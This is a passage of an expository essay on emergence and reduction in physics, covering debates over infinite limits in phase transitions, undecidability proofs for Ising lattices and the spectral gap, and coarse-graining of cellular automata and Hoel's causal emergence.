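The American philosopher Robert Batterman thinks that infinity is indispensable. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (Lavis, Kühn and Frigg, 2021) collects the main passages. Batterman argued in 2005 that thermodynamics is right to represent phase transitions as mathematical breaks, and that without the infinite limit statistical mechanics would miss "a genuine feature of the world". He called his own view, that understanding finite systems requires infinite ones, a "manifestly outlandish proposal". If he is right,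 a theory of finitely many atoms cannot explain why a kettle boils, and the explanation is not a reduction.

The weak point is the assumption that real transitions are discontinuous. Norton (2012) points out in *Approximation and Idealization* that establishing this would refute the atomic theory of matter, because a finite number of atoms cannot produce a true discontinuity. Experiments show only that the change is very steep. Menon and Callender add that a transition looks gradual from close up. When vapour condenses, small droplets form and most shrink again, until one becomes large enough to keep growing. Simulations of finite Ising magnets show the same process. Batterman himself later called his talk of physical singularities sloppy and preferred the term "qualitative change".

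Butterfield, a philosopher of physics at Cambridge, argues that emergence and reduction are compatible. He defines emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust compared with that of the parts or of smaller systems, and reduction as deducing one theory from another using definitions that connect them. In the limit of infinite size, physicists can deduce a perfectly sharp transition, so this behaviour is both emergent and reduced. A weaker version of the behaviour already appears in finite systems, and only this version is physically real.

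Butterfield describes a sequence of curves to show that nothing mysterious happens at infinity. The Nth curve equals −1 on the left and +1 on the right, and between −1/N and 1/N it rises in a straight line with slope N. Every curve in the sequence is continuous, but the limit has a jump. Someone who checks only whether each curve is continuous will miss how steadily the curves approach that jump as N grows. The tanh formula for N spins shows that a magnet in a changing field behaves in nearly the same way. Physicists can therefore use the infinite limit because it is convenient and accurate, without believing that any magnet is infinite.

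This is a good answer for a single magnet, but Batterman has a better argument from universality. The argument depends on fixed points, and a finite magnet never settles at one, because repeated coarse-graining eventually leaves no spins to combine. Menon and Callender concede that a point cannot be "almost" fixed. In 2017 Batterman challenged critics to explain how they would find a fixed point without coarse-graining infinitely often.

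Lavis and colleagues reply that physicists can simply solve the equation K′ = K. The equation relates the couplings of two finite systems, and the triangular example needed only two neighbouring blocks of three spins. For harder models, a computer can follow a magnet's path until it lingers near a fixed point, then use that location as a first guess for solving the equations.

Menon and Callender explain why finite magnets show universal exponents at all. They treat 1/N as one more parameter, which grows with every coarse-graining. A large magnet starts with a tiny value, so it passes very close to the fixed point before moving away. Its behaviour differs noticeably from that of an infinite magnet only when the correlation length reaches the size of the sample, which happens at about

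1 − T/Tc ≈ (a/L)^(1/ν)

where a is the distance between atoms and L is the width of the sample. Vojta gives ν as about 0.71 for three-dimensional magnets whose spins can point in any direction. If a centimetre cube of iron behaves like this, the difference appears only within some 20 billionths of a kelvin of the critical temperature.

For thin films the effect is much larger. In a uniaxial magnet 100 atoms thick, the exponents should change from three-dimensional to two-dimensional values within about 0.07 per cent of Tc. Butterfield uses these *cross-over* effects to show that a finite system can gain emergent behaviour and then lose it. *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) develops the same case in more detail.

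Norton's distinction between an *approximation* and an *idealisation* clarifies the remaining disagreement. An approximation is an inexact description of a real system, while an idealisation is a different system that resembles it. When something goes to infinity, the limit of a system's properties can differ from the properties of the infinite system. If someone stretches a ball of radius 1 further and further in one direction, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, about 2.36. Its shape approaches an infinitely long cylinder of radius 1, which has a ratio of 2. Infinite systems can even violate the conservation of energy. For example, an infinite chain of masses joined by springs can start moving by itself. Norton argues that the renormalisation group needs only the limits of the properties of finite systems, so it uses an approximation and never has to assume an infinite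 magnet.

In *Infinite Idealizations*, Norton also separates two meanings of "level" that the debate confuses. One distinguishes molecular from thermodynamic descriptions, and the other distinguishes systems with few components from systems with many. A theory of three water molecules does not explain boiling, but a theory of 10²⁵ may, and it would still be entirely about molecules.

Physicists still need a definition of a phase transition that applies to finite systems, such as the water boiling in a kettle. Mainwood proposed that a finite system has a phase transition if its infinite version would have a break in the free energy. Under this definition, even four spins in a square have a phase transition, so Mainwood suggested limiting it to large systems. Lavis and colleagues prefer to compare systems of increasing size and check whether their behaviour approaches that of the infinite one.

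Recent papers still disagree about the role of the infinite limit. *Not Quite Killing It* (2025) sides with Butterfield, Menon and Callender, and warns against confusing the properties of an idealisation with those of the real system. *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation* (2026) credits Batterman with an advance in identifying where emergence happens. *Dynamics of states of infinite quantum systems as a cornerstone of the second law of thermodynamics* (2026) contains a conjecture closer to Batterman's view: infinite systems may be essential for understanding how matter approaches equilibrium, because the limit of infinite time makes sense only for them. But it also describes the infinite Ising magnet as extremely close to the real one, which is enough for Butterfield's argument.

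Batterman is right that physicists understand universality by studying systems in the limit of infinite size. But his critics have the better argument about reduction, because they can also derive from finite systems how well the infinite model works and where it fails.

### What universality makes predictable

Near a critical point, physicists can predict a material's exponents without knowing what it is made of, as long as they know its dimension and symmetry. The critical temperature is harder to predict, because it depends on the particular atoms and the forces between them. Even in the triangular example, the estimate of ν was off by 13 per cent, and the critical coupling was off by 22 per cent. (The exact coupling is 0.275.)

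The exponents therefore let us predict how a system behaves near a phase transition without tracking each of its parts, but only because the system is large. In a cluster of a few dozen atoms, a large share of the atoms are on the surface, and the details of their arrangement matter. Here the whole is easier to predict than its parts, just as the pressure of a gas is easier to predict than the paths of its molecules. This counts against a simple reading of Anderson, that adding parts always makes a system harder to predict.

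The history supports Anderson's actual claim much better. Physicists knew the Ising model's one-line rule for decades before they could explain why β is about 0.32. They first predicted 1/2, and correcting that required the ideas of coarse-graining, flow and fixed points, which nobody would find by looking at a pair of spins.

The shortcut doesn't always work. Universality is of little use for predicting the behavior of water at room temperature, which is far from its critical point. Menon and Callender note that clusters of galaxies have no proper thermodynamic limit, because gravity acts over long distances. For some specially designed Ising lattices, no algorithm can answer every question about how an infinite lattice will behave.

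## Mathematical proofs that some large systems cannot be predicted

Some questions about large systems have been proved unanswerable by any computer, however much memory it has and however long it runs. The failures of prediction discussed so far, by contrast, could all be due to people's lack of time, memory or imagination. Physicists were already familiar with unpredictability from quantum chance and from chaos, in which tiny errors in the starting data grow quickly. In *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory*, Tachikawa (2022) describes undecidability as a third kind. It can arise even when a system involves no chance and its starting state is known exactly.

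### Turing machines and the halting problem

The proofs rest on a result that the British mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936. A *Turing machine* is a simple imaginary computer. It has an endless tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. The head is in one of a fixed number of internal states. A table of rules determines what the head does for each combination of state and symbol. For example, if the head is in state A and reads 0, it might write 1, move right and switch to state B. The machine stops if it enters a special halting state.

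Turing machines are slow, but most mathematicians accept that they can carry out any calculation a person could do by following rules. Some are *universal*. Given a description of another machine on its tape, a universal machine does whatever the other machine would do, much as an ordinary computer runs any program.

The *halting problem* asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Running the program isn't enough to answer this. If it stops, the answer is yes, but if it is still going after a billion years, it might stop a second later. Turing proved that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. In outline:

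1. Suppose there were a program H that could always tell whether any program halts on any input.
2. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text.
3. If H answers yes, D goes into an endless loop. If H answers no, D halts.
4. Now run D on its own text. If D halts, H must have answered no, which was wrong. If D never halts, H must have answered yes, which was also wrong.
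5. So H cannot exist.

This makes the halting problem *undecidable*, meaning that no single algorithm answers correctly for every program. The term applies only to classes of questions, because for any one program, either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting result to almost every other question about what programs do. Under *Rice's theorem*, any question about the relation between a program's inputs and outputs is undecidable, unless the answer is the same for all programs. For example, no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program squares its input, although many individual programs are easy to analyse. Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues point out in their 2024 review, *Undecidability in Physics*, that the theorem rules out a perfect antivirus program.

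To apply such a result to physics, someone has to build a computer out of a physical system's components, so that a question about the system becomes a question about the computer.

### A magnet that records a computation

*More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) gives such a proof for the Ising model of a magnet. The paper calls Anderson's own examples largely speculative. Its model is an infinite square grid that repeats one block of spins and the pattern of couplings between them. Each spin is 0 or 1, so it can store a bit.

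The first step is to make blocks of spins act as logic gates. A NAND gate has two inputs, a and b, and its output c is 0 only if both inputs are 1. Suppose three spins have the energy

E = 3 − 2a − 2b − 3c + ab + 2ac + 2bc

This is an ordinary Ising energy, with a coupling for each pair of spins and a field on each spin. It equals 0 for the four combinations in which c is the correct output and at least 1 for the other four. At the lowest energy, c is therefore the NAND of the other two spins. On a square grid no three spins are all neighbours of one another, so a real block needs some extra spins. Engineers can make any logic circuit from NAND gates and wiring, and Gu and colleagues show how to make blocks for the wiring too.

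Next they arrange the blocks to imitate a *cellular automaton*, a row of cells that all update at once by the same rule, each according to its own state and its neighbours'. One strip of blocks computes the next state of every cell. Other blocks make three copies of each result, because it is an input to the next update of the cell and of both its neighbours, and move the copies into place. The strip below computes the following time step in the same way. In the lowest-energy state every gate is correct, so the lattice records the automaton's entire run from top to bottom. An external magnetic field fixes the spins along the top edge, which sets the starting state.

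Some cellular automata are universal, meaning they can run any computer program. What happens in such an automaton can depend on whether a program halts. Live cells might spread without limit if it does, and most cells might stay dead if it doesn't. So the automaton's *prosperity*, the proportion of cells alive averaged over all space and time, is undecidable.

The last step connects this to magnetisation, which an experimenter could measure. Gu and colleagues replace the copying blocks with "magnifier" blocks, which still copy their input but are also full of spins that all match it. The magnifiers can be arbitrarily large. If they cover 99 per cent of the lattice, the proportion of spins in state 1 is within one percentage point of the prosperity. An algorithm that could work out the magnetisation of every such lattice, even roughly, would therefore solve the halting problem. The same argument,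 with other magnifiers, applies to how far correlations between spins extend and to the number of lowest-energy states.

The proof applies only to an infinite lattice in its lowest-energy state, which means at a temperature of absolute zero, with its top edge held by a field that varies from place to place. At any higher temperature, an infinite lattice would contain some faulty gates, and one wrong output can cause errors in everything below it. Gu and colleagues expect the result to extend to higher temperatures but do not prove it.

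Their conclusion that any law for these large-scale quantities "must be logically independent of the fundamental interactions" is too strong. The couplings and the field fix the lowest-energy states, so the parts still determine the whole. Some large-scale laws also follow from the couplings, including the law linking magnetisation to prosperity, on which the proof depends. The proof does rule out a general method for calculating the magnetisation from the couplings.

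The result also implies that for any reliable set of axioms, there is some lattice whose magnetisation nobody can prove from them. If every true statement about magnetisation had a proof from those axioms, a computer could go through all possible proofs in order until it found the right one. That would be a general method, which the result rules out. This is the first evidence here against derivation in principle, at least if a derivation must have a finite number of steps.

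### The spectral gap

The best-known result of this kind concerns the *spectral gap* of a quantum system, which is the difference between its lowest energy and its next lowest. In a system with a gap, distant parts are only weakly correlated, and a small enough disturbance cannot excite the system. When the gap closes, the system can go through a phase transition. Physicists have studied the gaps of particular models for decades. Anderson raised the question of the gap in 1973 for magnets on lattices where the couplings cannot all be satisfied at once.

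Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved that no algorithm can take a description of the forces between neighbouring particles and always determine whether the system has a gap between its lowest energy and the next. Their particles sit on a flat square grid, interact only with their nearest neighbours, and obey the same rules everywhere. A gapped system has a single lowest-energy state and a gap that stays above some fixed size as the grid grows. A gapless system has, in the infinite limit, a continuous range of energies starting at the lowest. The problem is undecidable even when the system is guaranteed to be one or the other.

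The proof builds a system that is gapped if a certain program halts and gapless if it doesn't.

1. The lowest-energy state of a row of particles can contain the whole run of a computer. If ψₜ is the state of the computer after t steps, the row settles into an equal quantum mixture of "time 0 and ψ₀", "time 1 and ψ₁" and so on. Interactions between neighbours are enough to enforce this, because each step changes only a small part of the computer.
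2. The program is stored in the strength of one interaction, as the binary digits of an angle. A quantum algorithm called phase estimation reads out the digits and passes them to a universal Turing machine. The kinds of particle therefore stay the same for every program.
3. Reaching the halting state costs extra energy. For a single computer this cost shrinks towards zero as the row gets longer, so Cubitt and colleagues run many computers at once. They use a set of tiles, discovered by Raphael Robinson, that can cover the plane only in a pattern that never repeats. The pattern contains squares of ever larger sizes, with a computer along one edge of each. If the program halts, every square that is large enough adds a little energy, and the total grows without limit as the lattice grows. If it never halts, the total stays just below zero.
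4. Finally, they combine this with a well-understood gapless system and add one separate state with an energy of exactly zero. If the program halts, the computing states are pushed far up, and the zero state is left alone at the bottom with a gap of at least 1. If it doesn't halt, the gapless system's continuous range of energies lies at the bottom.

The last step also works with other systems in place of the gapless one, so, as Tachikawa notes, essentially any property of the lowest-energy state is undecidable for such lattices.

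Cubitt and colleagues showed that, for some particular system, nobody can prove from the axioms of mathematics whether it has a gap, but they could not say which system. *A Note on the Second Spectral Gap Incompleteness Theorem* (Cubitt, 2021) identified an example. The example starts from a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and halts if it finds one. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that the consistency of such axioms cannot be proved from the axioms themselves, so nobody can prove from them whether this program halts, or whether the matching system has a gap. This is less damaging to physics than it sounds, because physicists rely on ordinary mathematics being free of contradictions whenever they do a calculation. Anyone who believes that it is can conclude that the program runs for ever and that the system on the square grid is gapless.

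Some physical systems were known to have undecidable properties before the 2015 theorem. Tachikawa traces such results back to 1986, when Robert Geroch and James Hartle pointed out that one can build a computer within classical mechanics. This was not very surprising, because classical mechanics covers machines of every kind. The 2015 theorem surprised physicists because it holds for a much narrower class of systems, in which it seemed unlikely that one could build a computer.

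### Simpler systems and small changes

*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension (2018)* extends the theorem to chains of particles. This was unexpected because chains are usually the easiest quantum systems to handle. Fast algorithms can find the lowest-energy states of all gapped chains, and heat does not cause phase transitions in a chain. Robinson's tiles don't fit on a chain, so the proof uses marker particles to divide it into segments, each with its own copy of the computer. The lowest-energy state has many segments just long enough for the program to finish if the program halts, and a single segment covering the whole chain if it never does.

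Real crystals often look the same after a quarter turn, but the 2015 model does not, because its forces along rows differ from those along columns. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2024) proved in *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians* that the problem stays undecidable for models with this symmetry. They had to use forces among four particles at a time, and the models still differ from their mirror images.

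Two years later the same pair found how delicate the chain model is. In *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026), they add an arbitrarily small energy ε to each marker, and the problem becomes decidable for the altered family. In the original model, the energy of a marker cancels that of its segment almost exactly. What remains is a tiny bonus for a segment in which the program halts, and for a segment of w particles this bonus is at most

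1/2^(2^w)

in suitable units. Once ε is larger than the bonus, long segments no longer lower the energy. If ε is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, this happens for every segment of nine particles or more. A computer then only has to check a limited number of short chains to find out whether there is a gap.

The theorem still holds for chains in general. No algorithm works for every possible chain, because some are finely balanced. But no laboratory could make a chain with its energies balanced to one part in 10¹⁰⁰, so we can conclude little about real materials from this particular family. Other undecidable families may not be as fragile.

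### Lattices that change at a certain size

Physicists often study small samples or simulations of increasing size, then extend the trend to large systems. This method fails for the systems in the 2015 proof. As the lattice grows, it looks more and more gapless, until a gap of 1 suddenly appears at some size. No algorithm can compute that size for every program. However, these models need particles with an enormous number of possible states.

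*Size-Driven Quantum Phase Transitions* (Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues, 2015) describes much simpler lattices with the same kind of jump. Up to a threshold size, the lowest-energy state is classical, with every spin in a definite state of its own. In any larger lattice, it is the lowest-energy state of physicist Alexei Kitaev's *toric code*, a model in which the spins are entangled across the whole lattice. The gap stays constant up to the threshold, so it cannot be used to predict the jump.

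The threshold of 84, for spins with seven possible states, can be worked out by hand. Two of the seven states belong to the toric code. The other five act as colours, and the energy is low only if neighbouring colours match according to certain rules. These rules produce three kinds of row. One repeats every 4 columns and another every 3. The third counts 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3 and so repeats every 7. All three finish a cycle together only after a number of columns that 4, 3 and 7 all divide, and the smallest such number is

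4 × 3 × 7 = 84

At that point a small pattern appears that occurs nowhere else in the cycle, and Bausch and colleagues attach an energy penalty to it. In a lattice up to 84 sites wide, the coloured state can avoid the penalty and has an energy of −1. In a wider lattice, its energy is at least ½. The lowest energy of the toric code lies between these values at every size, so the system's lowest-energy state switches from the coloured state to that of the toric code once the lattice is more than 84 sites wide.

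| States per spin | Threshold (sites per side) | Width if sites are 0.3 nanometres apart |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 4.5 nanometres |
| 7 | 84 | 25 nanometres |
| 8 | 420 | 126 nanometres |
| 9 | 3.3 × 10⁷ | 1 centimetre |
| 10 | 5.2 × 10³⁶⁵³⁴ | far wider than the observable universe |

The last two thresholds come from a different construction. A *Busy Beaver* is the Turing machine that runs longest before halting, among all halting machines with the same number of internal states. Bausch and colleagues encode its run in the colours, and once the lattice is big enough for the machine to halt, the classical state's energy is too high for it to remain the ground state. With five internal states, the machine runs for about 47 million steps. Busy Beaver running times grow faster than any function a computer can calculate, and so do the thresholds as the number of states per spin rises.

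The effect is more robust in these lattices than in the chain with markers. It does not depend on finely tuned forces, it survives weak disturbances, and an experimenter could in principle see it at temperatures above absolute zero. Bausch and colleagues still think it unlikely that anything similar happens in the systems physicists usually simulate.

The 84-site lattice is a good example of more being different, but its behavior can be predicted from its components. Someone who has only observed small lattices will be wrong about large ones, but can find the threshold with a line of arithmetic by studying the matching rules. A trend across sizes is therefore a poor substitute for understanding the parts. Prediction fails only for the family as a whole, which has ever more states per spin and no general method of finding the threshold.

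### Finite systems and NP-hardness

A computer can find the lowest-energy state of any finite Ising magnet by checking every arrangement of its spins, so the problem is decidable. But a hundred spins have about 10³⁰ arrangements, and checking them at a billion billion per second would take about 40,000 years.

Francisco Barahona proved in 1982 that finding the lowest-energy state is *NP-hard* for some kinds of finite Ising magnet, including three-dimensional grids in which some couplings favour agreement between neighbouring spins and others favour disagreement. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, as with a sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. "Fast" here means that the time grows as a power of the problem's size rather than exponentially. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard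 problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

If they are right, no fast method can find the lowest-energy state of every one of these magnets. This result is weaker than undecidability but more relevant to real materials, because it doesn't require an infinite lattice. Like undecidability, it applies to a class as a whole, and many individual magnets in the hard class are easy to solve. Fast methods also exist for magnets on a flat grid with no external field.

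Physicists also may not need to predict the lowest-energy state. Magnets with mixed couplings, known as *spin glasses*, usually get stuck in some other state as they cool. In that case, the hard problem is to find a state that the magnet never reaches.

### What the proofs mean for real materials

None of these theorems shows that any particular magnet is unpredictable. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that many periodic Ising models are solvable, but suggest that nobody has found an exact solution to the three-dimensional model because none may exist. Their theorem doesn't support this, because the standard three-dimensional model has the same coupling everywhere and no program encoded in it. Physicists have also calculated the model's critical exponents accurately without an exact solution.

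The systems were also designed for these proofs. Cubitt and colleagues call theirs "highly artificial". Castilla-Castellano and Lucia wrote in 2024 that such models are often convoluted, and they regard it as an open question whether the problems become decidable for sufficiently simple or realistic systems. The symmetry result is a small step towards an answer, since it shows that one realistic feature is not enough to make the problems decidable.

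The most serious objection is that real materials are finite. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, some of whom helped write the magnet and spectral gap proofs, accept this in their review. They write that undecidability is a property of the mathematical model, not of the physical system, and that an undecidable problem must always involve an infinity somewhere, such as infinitely many particles or infinite precision. An experimenter who measures a real sample will get a definite value.

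Gu and colleagues reply that physicists need infinite systems to understand finite ones, as with phase transitions. But Butterfield and Norton defended the infinite limit because large finite magnets behave almost exactly like it. The undecidable models lack this justification, because no algorithm can determine in general how large a sample must be before it resembles the limit. The properties of the infinite lattice are the wrong guide to a block of material far below that size.

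Emiliano Ippoliti and Sergio Caprara argued in 2021 that the spectral gap theorem means little because a computer can work out any finite system. Tachikawa objects that the calculation grows exponentially with the number of particles, so nobody could do it for a large system. That is true, but Dirac described this difficulty in 1929, and physicists did not need a theorem about infinite lattices to discover it. The better reply is that the proofs led to the lattices with sudden thresholds, which are finite and can mislead experimenters.

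### Theories of everything

Gu and colleagues concluded that a theory of everything would be only part of what people need to understand the universe, because they may still need experiments and simulations to find the large-scale laws. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) goes much further.

1. A theory of everything would consist of a finite set of axioms, with rules for calculating from them, and would have to include ordinary arithmetic.
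2. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent theory of this kind leaves some true statements unprovable.
3. Physics contains real examples of undecidable questions, such as whether a system has a spectral gap or settles into thermal equilibrium.
4. So no theory based purely on algorithms can be complete, and physics needs an additional, non-algorithmic way of certifying truths.
5. A computer simulation is purely algorithmic, so the universe cannot be one.

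The argument is weakest in its use of the word "complete." A physical theory can give the correct law for every event without providing a method for answering every question about the infinite future. Conway's Game of Life has a complete set of rules that fit in two sentences, and a laptop can run it. It is also universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer can, so no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will die out. The Game of Life is therefore a counterexample to step 5, which rules out simulated worlds with undecidable questions.

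Faizal and colleagues also treat undecidable properties in physics as evidence that nature contains non-algorithmic truths. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues had already explained that this does not follow, because a measurement on a finite sample gives an answer about that sample, whereas the undecidable question was about an infinite one. The remaining support for the claim is an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can recognise truths that no formal system can prove. To do that reliably, people would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent, and there is little reason to think they do.

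## Computer experiments with simple rules

People choose the rule of a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, so the rule cannot be wrong, and the only open question is what follows from it. By contrast, when physicists fail to predict a large system, they may have the wrong laws for its parts, as Maxwell did with his hard balls. John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam introduced cellular automata in the 1940s as a possible way to simulate how living things reproduce.

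The simplest kind of cellular automaton is a single row of cells, each with the value 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule gives a 0 or 1 for each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 of these *elementary* rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them by reading each rule's eight results as a binary number.

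| Cell and its neighbours | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### Rule 90 and its shortcut

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Let x ⊕ y be 1 when x and y differ and 0 when they are the same, and let a(i, t) be the value of cell i at step t. The rule is then

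a(i, t + 1) = a(i − 1, t) ⊕ a(i + 1, t)

Applying it twice gives

a(i, t + 2) = a(i − 2, t) ⊕ a(i, t) ⊕ a(i, t) ⊕ a(i + 2, t)

The two middle terms are equal, so they cancel. What remains is the same rule with neighbours two cells away. Doubling the number of steps again and again gives

a(i, t + 2ⁿ) = a(i − 2ⁿ, t) ⊕ a(i + 2ⁿ, t)

With this shortcut, seven jumps cover a million steps, because a million is the sum of seven powers of two. The final value of a cell therefore depends on just 128 cells in the starting row. Simulating the same cell step by step would take about a trillion updates.

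Rule 90 turns a random starting row into rows that look just as random. An automaton can therefore look unpredictable and still have a very simple formula.

### Rule 110 and computational irreducibility

No such formula is known for Rule 110. Its cells form small patterns that travel across a regular background and collide. With the right starting row, these collisions can carry out any computation, so Rule 110 is universal, like the Game of Life. Some questions about its long-run behaviour are therefore undecidable.

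In papers from 1984 and 1985, Wolfram made a broader claim. He called a system *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its state after t steps with much less work than running it for t steps. His evidence came from watching many automata on a computer. He sorted them into four classes:

1. rules that settle into a steady state
2. rules that produce repeating or nested patterns
3. rules that look random
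4. rules with moving structures that interact in complicated ways.

Wolfram conjectured that most rules in the last two classes are irreducible. He also argued that irreducible systems are common in nature, and that this is why physicists have so much trouble with complex systems.

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, knew of only one elementary rule that had been proved irreducible, Rule 110. The proof relies on universality, Rule 110's ability to imitate other computers, which it does without slowing them down too much. If Rule 110 allowed shortcuts from every starting row, as Rule 90 does, people could use them to speed up every computer program in the same way. But computer scientists have proved that some programs can't be sped up that much.

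This does not rule out smaller shortcuts, or large ones from particular starting rows. A row of zeros, for example, never changes. Wolfram's claims about most complex-looking rules and about nature remain conjectures. If they are right, simulation is the only way to find out what many systems do, which makes those systems weakly emergent in Bedau's sense.

### Israeli and Goldenfeld's search for coarse rules

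Irreducibility concerns the exact value of every cell, and physicists rarely want that much detail about anything. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore asked whether an automaton that is hard to predict cell by cell might have a simpler large-scale description. They describe the method most fully in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006):

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells. Run the original rule for N steps on every possible set of three neighbouring blocks. This gives an exact rule for whole blocks, with no information lost.
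2. Choose a labelling that gives some different blocks the same label. This is the coarse-graining.
3. Check whether the labels of three neighbouring blocks always fix the next label of the middle one. If they don't, reject the labelling and try another.

A labelling that passes satisfies the equation Carroll and Parola later used to define emergence, where one step of the coarse rule corresponds to N steps of the original rule. They allowed the equation to hold approximately, but here it must hold exactly for every starting row.

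Even with two labels, there are 65,534 possible labellings for blocks of four cells and over four billion for blocks of five, so Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all the two-label versions only up to blocks of four. For larger blocks, they merged two block states and then made whatever further mergers the equation required. They stopped when the labels were consistent or when every block had the same label, which counts as a failure.

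Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including rules from all four of Wolfram's classes. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right swapped, 0 and 1 swapped, or both. They suspected that they had failed on these rules only because they ran out of computing power.

### A worked example with Rule 146

The output of Rule 146 looks random, and the rule may be irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its row of cells into blocks of three and labelled a block 1 if all three cells were 1, and 0 otherwise. The labels follow Rule 128, one of the simplest rules, in which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the previous step.

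The table above is enough to check this. Under Rule 146, a cell becomes 1 only from 111, 100 or 001. Suppose three cells in a row become 1. If the first came from 100, the second must have come from 001, and the third then came from 010 or 011, which both give 0. If the first came from 001, the second came from 010 or 011, which again give 0. The first must therefore have come from 111, and then so must the other two, so three 1s in a row can come only from five. By the same reasoning, five come only from seven, and seven from nine. A block is therefore full after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were full at the start, which is Rule 128.

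Anyone can use this to predict that a stretch of a thousand 1s will lose one cell from each end at every step and disappear after 500 steps, whatever the cells around it do. No new long stretch will ever form.

We can learn little about a typical row from the coarse rule, however. A block can be full after 30 steps only if 63 consecutive cells were 1 at the start. In a random row the chance of this is about one in nine billion billion, so the coarse forecast is soon a row of zeros. All the random-looking activity is in the details that the labels leave out.

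### What the 240 successes mean

A coarse version may be only slightly shorter than the original, or just as hard to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore distinguished rules that can be compressed from rules that have a predictable coarse version.

For Rule 110, they could merge only two of the 64 possible blocks of six cells, leaving 63 labels. With blocks of twelve, they could eliminate 1,131 of 4,096. These savings speed up a simulation but don't remove the need for one. Rule 110 also has a fully predictable coarse version, because it can never produce the pattern 01010. If each block of five cells is labeled 1 for this pattern and 0 for any other, every label is 0 after the first coarse step, which is a correct prediction but gives almost no information about the cells.

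A better case is a 14-state universal automaton by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled in the parts of its rule that the original design left open, then found a coarse version with four labels that never change. The labels track three kinds of lasting structure and leave out the complicated activity around them. So an automaton can have large-scale features that are easy to predict even when some questions about its cells are undecidable.

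Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road. A 1 is a cell with a car in it, and the car moves forward if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld labelled each pair of cells by whether it held no cars, one or two. These labels follow an exact rule of their own, and they show empty road, flowing traffic and jams. Someone can therefore use the labels to predict where the jams will be without tracking which cell of a pair each car is in.

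Coarse rules are surprisingly common. When cells are grouped in pairs and each pair gets one of two labels, about a third of the elementary rules have a coarse rule, compared with about one in 16 million randomly chosen rules with four states per cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld attribute this to the small size of the original rule, whose eight digits determine the whole table of the rule for a block, even when that table is enormous. After further computer tests, they expect almost every automaton to have a coarse version at a large enough scale. They have not proved this, and some of these versions will be as empty as Rule 110's.

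Irreducibility therefore does not by itself establish the limits on physics that Wolfram inferred from it. A system can be irreducible in detail yet predictable in the variables people care about, provided it has a coarse rule for those variables. Israeli and Goldenfeld concluded that the system determines which coarse descriptions work, and the observer can choose only among those.

### Hoel's causal emergence

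Israeli and Goldenfeld's test gives a yes-or-no answer, but other researchers have tried to measure how much a large-scale description adds. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and two colleagues proposed the best-known measure in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013). In their imagined experiment, an experimenter puts a system into each of its states equally often and sees which state comes next. The *effective information* is the number of bits of information the next state provides about the state the experimenter chose. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

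For a system with n states,

EI = (1/n) Σ pᵢⱼ log₂(n pᵢⱼ / cⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability of going from state i to state j, cⱼ is the sum of the probabilities of entering state j from each state, and the formula sums over all pairs of i and j.

A survey, *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2024), gives a small example with four states. From states 1, 2 and 3, the system moves to one of those three at random, with probability 1/3 each. From state 4 it stays where it is. Every cⱼ equals 1, so each of the first three states contributes log₂(4/3) = 0.415 and the fourth contributes log₂ 4 = 2:

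EI = (0.415 + 0.415 + 0.415 + 2) / 4 = 0.81 bits

Now let A stand for states 1 to 3 and B for state 4. A always leads to A, and B to B, so

EI = (log₂ 2 + log₂ 2) / 2 = 1 bit

The grouped description has a higher score than the detailed one because grouping hides the random movement among the first three states. Hoel calls this increase *causal emergence*. The components still determine everything that happens at the large scale.

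Even without randomness, a grouped description of a network can have more effective information than a detailed one. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) describes a network of six AND gates, each of which outputs 1 only if both its inputs were 1. Many different inputs produce the same output, so the output reveals little about the input. The detailed description has 2.43 bits of effective information, and the best grouping has 3 bits.

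### Whether the gain is real

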